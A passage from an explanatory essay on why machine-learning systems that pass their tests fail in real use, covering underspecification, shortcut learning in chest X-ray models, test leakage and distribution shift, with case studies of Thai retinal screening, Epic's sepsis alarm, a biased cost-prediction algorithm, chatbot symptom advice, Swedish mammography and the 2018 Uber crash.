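where *S* is the number of people who can still catch the disease, *N* is the population, β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days for which someone is infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so *S* is close to *N* and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. The early case counts therefore reveal only this difference. A high β with a short *D* fits them as well as a low β with a long *D*.

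Suppose that infections are growing at 0.1 per day. One fit is β = 0.3 and *D* = 5, and another is β = 0.15 and *D* = 20. The largest share of the population infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = β*D*. The first fit has *R* = 1.5 and predicts a peak of about 6%, while the second has *R* = 3 and predicts about 30%. A hospital planner would need to know which is right, but holding back some of the early days as a test set would not help, since both fits would pass. The planner would need other evidence, such as a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious.

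Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than the two in this model. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of image classifiers that differed only in the seed. One set was 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Another used Big Transfer, a larger network that had first learned from about 300 million images. They then ran stress tests, each designed to probe a particular weakness. Some used distorted ImageNet photographs, and one used ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

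| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation between seeds) | Big Transfer: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

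The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost identically on the ordinary test, but their scores on pixelated images varied roughly 20 times as much. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, most copies would score between 15% and 25%, and a developer who looked only at the ordinary test could not tell whether their copy was one of the better or worse ones.

The random seed doesn't explain most of the lost accuracy, though. Every copy of ResNet-50 lost more than 50 points on pixelated images, and the seed changed that loss by only a few points. The rest comes from the training photographs and the training method, which all the copies shared.

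The medical experiments used stress tests closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and compared them on different types of camera. The copies' performance varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. They also trained copies of a model that classifies skin conditions. Copies with similar overall accuracy differed in how well they did on particular skin types.

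The language experiments used BERT, a 2018 model that is pre-trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on examples of a specific task. Combining five random seeds for pre-training with 20 for fine-tuning produced 100 models for each task. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models had similar ordinary scores but differed in how much they relied on stereotypes, such as linking "nurse" with "she". The pre-training seed also affected this reliance, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may inherit behaviors that its own tests don't measure.

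The last medical example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time of day and removed some laboratory results to test whether copies of the model had learned about kidneys or about hospital routine, since the timing of a blood test partly reflects when staff do their rounds. Copies with similar test scores reacted differently to these changes, but they differed in the type of network unit as well as the seed, so the results can't be attributed to the seed alone.

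These experiments show that the problem arises in many kinds of model, but the researchers chose the stress tests to expose it, so the results do not show how often it causes harm.

### Shortcuts that raise the score

In the underspecified case, a good model and a bad one get the same test score. The bad one can also score higher. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers in the training and test data by relying on something other than what the developers care about. Kästner's slides include a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It does well on new pictures with the same layout but fails when the shapes are moved.

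Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on other patients from those two places and on the Indiana X-rays.

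The network had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set from NIH and Mount Sinai but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It scored higher on the pooled X-rays because it could also use the difference between the hospitals. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's, so about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, compared with only 20% of the others. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital, without using the image, would score 0.861.

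Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell where an X-ray was taken, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because in a sample of NIH images the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence from most of the 49 regions of the image taken separately.

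The pneumonia model could therefore have used the hospital as a shortcut, but this doesn't prove that it did. The best evidence is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied the link between hospital and disease. They trained a network on each of five groups of 20,000 patients. In every group, half the patients came from each hospital and the overall pneumonia rate was 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
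|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital gave no clue to the diagnosis, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at its training hospitals. Networks trained on rates that were further apart scored higher at the training hospitals and lower in Indiana. Developers who chose among the five networks by their scores at the training hospitals would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

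The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there were positive. The hospitals also labelled their images differently, and Mount Sinai labelled X-rays positive even when a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Networks trained at a single hospital did worse at each other's hospitals than at their own, but they did not do significantly worse in Indiana. Still, the pattern across the five groups is hard to explain unless the networks used a shortcut.

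The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish every emergency department X-ray in the test from those taken on the wards. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and that one department's stored images had black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognizing the department could also help a model predict pneumonia.

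In a more extreme case, during the Covid-19 pandemic, some researchers trained models on scans of adults with Covid-19 and used children's scans as the comparison. The models learned to tell adults from children, as *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes. A test set split off from the same data would have had the same flaw, so such a model could score almost perfectly. In a clinic for adults, it would report Covid-19 in every patient, so if a tenth of them had the disease, it would be right 10% of the time.

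*Machine Learning with Requirements* argues that when a model violates a requirement, its developers often knew that requirement before they collected any data. Anyone asked would have agreed that a Covid-19 detector must work among people of the same age. If the researchers had written that down, they could have checked the data against it before training a model.

### When is a shortcut a mistake?

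Some clues in an X-ray help predict disease even though they aren't signs of it. Hospitals tend to use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so an X-ray from a portable scanner is more likely to show something serious. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) argues that a model may be justified in using a correlation like this if it will still hold when the model is deployed, and if the model isn't meant to replace the human judgment that produces it. A tool that sorts a hospital's X-rays by urgency could reasonably take the scanner into account, but a tool meant to give a second opinion on the lungs should not, because the doctor already knows the patient was too ill to move.

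A shortcut can even produce good test results at every hospital and still be useless in practice. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH images labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Since hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the model might also pass a test at a new hospital. But in an emergency department it would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

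In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, the metal token is mainly an environment gap, because the link between token and disease holds in the test data but not elsewhere. The chest tube is closer to a requirement gap, because the developers wanted a model that finds untreated collapsed lungs, but the labels marked all collapsed lungs, treated or not. Testing at more hospitals helps much more with the token than with the tube.

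### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two classifiers each score 95% on a hospital's test images. One relies on how the disease looks, and the other relies on a mark that the hospital's scanner leaves, which matches the diagnosis in 95% of those images. A clinic then buys one of the classifiers. In the clinic's images, the disease looks the same, but the mark matches the diagnosis only 50% of the time.

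| | Hospital test | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the disease | 95% | 95% |
| Follows the mark | 95% | 50% |

The second classifier is now no better than chance. A larger test set from the hospital would not have revealed the problem, because the classifier gets 95% of that hospital's images right. If the mark had agreed with the diagnosis in 97% of the hospital's images, the second classifier would have won the comparison.

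Someone who suspected that the classifier relied on the mark could have found the problem in the original test. The mark doesn't match the diagnosis in 50 of the 1,000 test images. The classifier that follows the mark gets all 50 wrong, while the other classifier gets about 47 right if its errors are unrelated to the mark. Kästner's book calls such a subset a slice and recommends measuring accuracy separately on slices that matter for the system's purpose.

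If the clinic has both classifiers, it can also detect a failure without knowing about the mark or labelling any images. The two disagree on 9.5% of the hospital's images (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) and 50% of the clinic's. From this jump, the clinic could infer that at least one had stopped working, though not which. Developers could train several copies with different seeds to allow this check, but it would fail if every copy had learned the mark, because the copies would then agree even when they were wrong.

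### Leaks from the test data

A model can also pass because its test data were used to build it. Kästner's book gives an example with 200 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. No model can truly predict these labels with more than about 50% accuracy. In the example, the developer picks the 25 measurements that best match the labels across all 200 cases, and only then splits the cases into training and test sets. Some of the 10,000 measurements match the labels by chance, and because the developer selected them partly using the test labels, the model scored 76%.

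Leaks can be less obvious than this. If a patient has several scans and some end up in the training set and others in the test set, a model may recognise the patient and recall the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues avoided this in the NIH and Mount Sinai data by assigning each patient to only one set. A developer who predicts share prices needs to split the data by date, because it is much easier to guess Tuesday's price from Monday's and Wednesday's than from Monday's alone.

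A leak is an evaluation gap, which developers can close by splitting the data properly. A proper split would not have helped with the hospital marks or the children's scans, because those patterns were in all the data.

### Changes after the test

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ in their mix or character from those used to train and test it. The clinic's images were one example. The shift can also happen even if the model stays in one place. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first data set, which ran from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set, which ran until January 2022. The periods overlap, so the passage of time may not fully explain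 the drop.

The right answers can also change after a model has learned them. Kang and Kästner give the example of the preferences of a shop's customers. They also point out that a system can cause the change itself. If police send more patrols where a model predicts crime, they will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. People may also deliberately break the assumptions behind a model, for instance by altering a stop sign so that a car's camera misreads it.

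### Larger models and broader data

The models in the experiments by Zech and colleagues and by D'Amour and colleagues are small by the standards of 2026, but the results suggest that scale helps, though unevenly. Big Transfer beat ResNet-50 on every stress test, by 26 points on ObjectNet and by more than 40 on motion blur. Its copies also differed less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but they still weren't interchangeable. On altered contrast they differed more than ResNet-50's, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8, even though their ordinary scores were just as close together.

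Broader data probably helped in the pneumonia study too. The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, while the one trained only on Mount Sinai data scored 0.756 and the one trained only on NIH data scored 0.725. With so few positive cases, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the network with the most misleading test score was also the best one to use in Indiana.

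More data helps only if it separates the shortcut from what the model is meant to learn. If every Covid-19 scan comes from an adult and every other scan from a child, a model can pass its tests by detecting age instead of disease, and a million more such scans wouldn't change that. A hundred scans of healthy adults would help more, because a model that relied on age would misclassify them. A large model may also have useful knowledge from earlier training, such as what lungs look like, but nothing in the scans themselves would train it to use that knowledge.

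Testers usually look for shortcuts by giving a model a kind of input it was not trained on. With language models, it is harder to say what such an input would be. Kästner's book points out that they learn from so much text and code that it is increasingly difficult to imagine an input outside their training distribution. This makes shortcuts harder to test for, although it helps users, whose inputs are less likely to be unfamiliar to the model.

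Shortcuts also occur in newer uses of these models, where a user sets up a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model further. The model can pick up accidental patterns from those examples. If all the complaints marked "urgent" in a prompt happen to be long, the model may treat length as a sign of urgency. A test set of similar complaints would not reveal this, but a few short, urgent ones would.

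Stress tests can catch such problems but, like the known scenarios of ISO 21448, they cover only what someone has thought of. Zech and colleagues learned of the reversed images only by looking through the X-rays after the network had used the difference. Kästner recommends explanation tools, which are meant to show what a model's answer depended on. These may help, but Zech and colleagues found the tools of 2018 inexact, and a heat map that highlights the lungs doesn't prove that the model is detecting pneumonia there.

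Some recent work tries to prevent the problem earlier, when developers choose the data. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) proposes that engineers draw a diagram of causes and effects and derive requirements for the data from it. It illustrates the method with a prototype that detects cooling faults in electric motors. Engineers know, for instance, that a heavy load or a warm day can also make a motor run hot, so the data should include healthy motors under heavy load in summer and faulty ones under light load in winter. Otherwise a model could learn to detect hot weather instead of cooling faults.

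This depends on experts knowing the relevant causes, which seems realistic for a motor but much less so for a chatbot. Specifying training data remains an open challenge, according to the surveys that *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* cites. *From Failure to Alignment* (August 2026), which proposes its own framework, found that the field still needed a systematic process for working out the requirements of machine learning systems.

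## What happened when medical AI that had passed its tests reached patients?

The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained was never used to diagnose patients. Clinics and hospitals have started using other models because they did well in tests, and researchers have measured what happened after a few of them came into use.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. In its national screening programme, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who may take ten weeks to reply. Google developed a neural network that could grade a photograph in minutes.

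Before any clinic used the network on patients, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) compared it with the 13 people who graded photographs for the programme's 13 regions. The test used 29,943 photographs of 7,517 patients from the programme's archives, taken with several makes of camera, which made it much broader than a test on one hospital's images. The network caught 97.0% of the cases serious enough to refer, while the human graders caught 74.0%. Of the other cases, the network correctly cleared 95.7% and the graders 98.2%.

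These figures exclude about 15% of the photographs, which the network, the human grader or both had judged too poor to grade. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well the network recognises disease, but clinic staff still have to decide what to do with patients whose photographs can't be graded.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using the network in 11 Thai clinics. The visits took place over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the network rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at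 another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. The images also had to go to remote servers over slow connections, and one nurse described a morning when the clinic screened only 10 patients in its first two hours.

Some nurses were annoyed when the network rejected photographs that they thought showed healthy eyes. The nurses may have been right about the eyes, but the photographs may still have been too poor to grade. In the 2018 test, specialists reviewed a sample of images whose quality the network and the human grader had rated differently, and they agreed with the network 71.5% of the time. Much of the harm came from the rule that patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel to a specialist.

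A rough calculation shows the effect of that rule. Suppose each patient has one photograph, the network rejects 21% of photographs whether or not the eye is healthy, and it grades the rest as accurately as in the 2018 test. Of 100 patients who need no referral, 79 get a grade, and the network wrongly refers about 3 of them. The other 21 also have to travel because their photographs were rejected. About 24 people therefore make an unnecessary trip, while a planner using the published figures would expect 4.

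The system had an environment gap because its accuracy figures covered only gradable photographs, and the clinics produced many that couldn't be graded. It also had a requirement gap, because a specification for grading photographs doesn't cover whether patients go home with an answer or how many needless trips are acceptable. Without changing the network, the researchers reduced the requirement gap during the study by having eye specialists review rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

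The network's accuracy held up well in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The network caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and the two were about equally good at clearing everyone else. (The 2018 figure of 97.0% is for a milder threshold of disease, so it isn't directly comparable.) But image quality remained a problem. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports image rejection rates of 8% to 39% in Thailand, which suggests that some places had much more trouble than others.

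Even good accuracy in real clinics doesn't show that fewer people go blind. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the 2022 study did not prove that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend their referral appointment. If there are too few specialists to treat the patients the network finds, faster screening may only lengthen the queue for treatment.

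### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of the people who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use records software from Epic Systems, which includes a model that gives each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model*. The company reported an AUC (the measure Zech and colleagues used for their pneumonia network) of 0.76 to 0.83.

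In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital system. The model's AUC was 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It raised an alert in nearly one in five stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. It also missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

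An alarm is most useful when doctors have missed something. Healthcare Innovation reports that, of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, and attributed the difference to how each side defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

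Epic's test was a sound verification, but it used the wrong definition. This was a requirement gap, because hospitals wanted to know about sepsis before their doctors did, and Epic's labels didn't represent that.

A second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, measured how much the timing mattered. The researchers took scores the model had already produced in normal operation and calculated the AUC with three different time cutoffs. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results.

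| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Clinicians order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, so the last row covers the period in which a warning could have given them new information. In that period, the model did barely better than chance. The researchers suspect that some of its inputs reflected the clinicians' suspicions, which would be the same kind of shortcut as relying on chest tubes in the NIH X-rays.

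### The second version of the alarm

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Its developers replaced the billing codes used in training with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both signs of infection and failing organs.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own finding of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When they also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test (a blood test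 for poor circulation), the new version's AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The new version therefore has much less of the timing problem. As of August 2025, however, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

The results varied a lot between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. The AUC therefore doesn't reflect that the alarm gives these patients no dependable warning.

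The AUC also doesn't measure how many alerts staff will get. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, with the alerts hidden from staff. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At the threshold Epic suggests for a first evaluation, the model flagged 62% of the patients with sepsis and 12.4% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, that means about 20 correct alerts and 120 false ones, although the AUC was a respectable 0.86.

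That calculation uses only each patient's highest score. Clinicians receive new scores continually and have to judge each alert when it appears. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the average AUC dropped to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They then simulated a common remedy, silencing the alarm for eight hours after it goes off, and the AUC fell to 0.53. This is probably because patients who are about to develop sepsis often set off an early alert, and the silence then covers the hours in which a warning would have been useful.

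The hourly results may be worse than many hospitals would get, because Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local tuning. Wong and colleagues studied tuned versions. They also looked at individual scores and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. But they too found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within those 12 hours.

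Even the number of patients with sepsis depends on which definition is used. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a locally trained copy of the new version against three definitions in official or scientific use. The model ran silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
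|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Rating the quality of hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A company could honestly report any of these AUCs for the same model and the same patients. The AUC also depends on the mix of patients. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, rather than 0.89. Doctors are more likely to need advice about the admitted patients.

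All three definitions are also limited as tests of an early warning. Sepsis-3, as these researchers applied it, counts only patients for whom someone eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. If every doctor missed a case, the data would show no sepsis, and a correct alert would count as false. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not try to measure whether the alarm reduces deaths. Epic has narrowed the requirement gap, but these studies don't establish that patients are better off with the alarm on.

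### Predicting costs to find the sick

Doctors who used the first sepsis alarm could notice that it went off too late or for the wrong patients. The fault was harder to see in a tool that many US health systems used to select patients for extra care, because its predictions were accurate.

Health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so a commercial algorithm ranks patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such algorithm. Patients it ranked in the top 3% qualified automatically, and it referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctor for consideration. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

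The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. It did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare the scores with both the costs the algorithm was built to predict and the health needs the programme was meant to address.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median risk score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of risk scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

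Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that gave automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse readings for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. These readings are important evidence because they depend less than a count of diagnoses on how often someone sees a doctor.

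If *R* is the risk score, *C* is next year's cost and *H* is how ill the patient is, then the algorithm satisfied

E[*C* | *R*, Black] ≈ E[*C* | *R*, white]

but

E[*H* | *R*, Black] > E[*H* | *R*, white]

where E means the average among patients with that score. Both can be true because Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to poorer relations between Black patients and the health system. An algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would have reproduced this difference in full, so improving its accuracy would not have helped.

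This is an almost pure requirement gap, because the patients came from the population the tool was meant for and the costs were the actual ones. Testing on a fresh sample would have confirmed that the algorithm worked as specified. So would the industry's own measure, since the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading tools by how accurately they predicted costs.

There were reasonable grounds for using costs. The programmes exist partly to save money, and sicker patients generally cost more. Costs are also easy to get from insurance records, whereas there is no single agreed measure of health. But whoever chose the cost data was also deciding, without making it explicit, whether the programme was for expensive patients or ill ones.

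Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the choice by training three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They tested all three on patients they had held back from training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
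|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was the best at its own task, so a developer's choice would have depended on whether they compared the models on costs or on illness. The model that did best on illness selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the one that did best on costs.

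The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They did not need a new training method or any information about race. They tested the new label only on recorded data, so the result does not show whether the patients it would select would benefit.

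Human review had not fixed the problem. Doctors made the final decision for most candidates, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the health system had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Doctors can correct scores only for the patients they consider, and they have little reason to consider a patient with a low score.

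### Chatbots and the people who consult them

In each of these cases, medical staff stood between the model and the patient. Many people now describe their symptoms directly to a chatbot, which makes the patient part of the system.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave participants written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

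| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better than the control group on either question, even though the model on its own could nearly always name a relevant condition when given the same scenarios.

Performance fell partly because participants often left out details that a doctor would have asked about, and the models answered anyway. It also fell because a model might mention the right condition among several others and the participant would settle on a different one. The models could also be sensitive to wording. Two participants described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

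The models' solo score depended on the assumption that the user gives a complete and orderly description of the case. Real users don't, so there was a gap between the test environment and actual use. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were a poor guide to where people would fail. This matters for developers who rely on simulated users to make their tests more realistic.

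The trial has limits too. The participants were acting out an illness, and someone with an actual headache might describe it more fully or push harder for an answer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions, which would address much of the problem. But a higher score on medical exam questions would not be evidence that they are.

### A success in breast cancer screening

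Swedish researchers have shown that a medical AI system can pass a demanding test in ordinary care. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this routine or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists.

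Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The rest were found before the woman's next screening. False alarms did not increase, and earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial addresses the weaknesses of the other evaluations fairly directly, because the women were ordinary screening participants, the radiologists made the decisions, and the researchers waited to see which cancers the screening had missed instead of relying only on labels from the day of the scan.

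The trial did not show that AI saves lives, which would take many more years and probably more women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. A clear fall in these cancers would be good evidence that AI finds dangerous cancers earlier. The detection rate alone could rise without much benefit to anyone if AI mainly found more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial also tested AI working with radiologists in Sweden, so it does not support removing the radiologists, and a country with different equipment or a different screening routine would need to check its own results.

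### How many devices get such a test?

Few AI devices have evidence of this quality. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked at 521 FDA-authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 had been through a randomised trial. The FDA often accepts equivalence to an older device in place of a clinical study, so a missing study doesn't mean the manufacturer broke a rule.

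*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 authorised devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

This is consistent with clinical testing catching faults before devices reach patients, but the link may have other causes. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may cut corners under pressure from investors, or have more customers to notice and report a fault. Recalls are also a poor way to detect the failures this section describes. Manufacturers recall devices that malfunction or give wrong readings, but the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues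 studied predicted costs as its makers intended.

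## What happened when automated cars met situations their designers had left out?

Makers of automated cars must also recall products with safety defects, and they often explain in their recall filings what the software was supposed to do. Two US agencies add their own findings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes.

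### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

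Herzberg was not at a crossing, and investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The sensors detected her in good time, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The timings below come from Fortune and *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the crash.

| Time before impact | What the software did |
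|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Classified Herzberg as a vehicle after radar detected her |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | Changed the classification several times and restarted its tracking each time |
| 1.5 seconds | Treated her as a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | Had reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan |
| 0.2 seconds | Alerted the operator that the car was slowing down |

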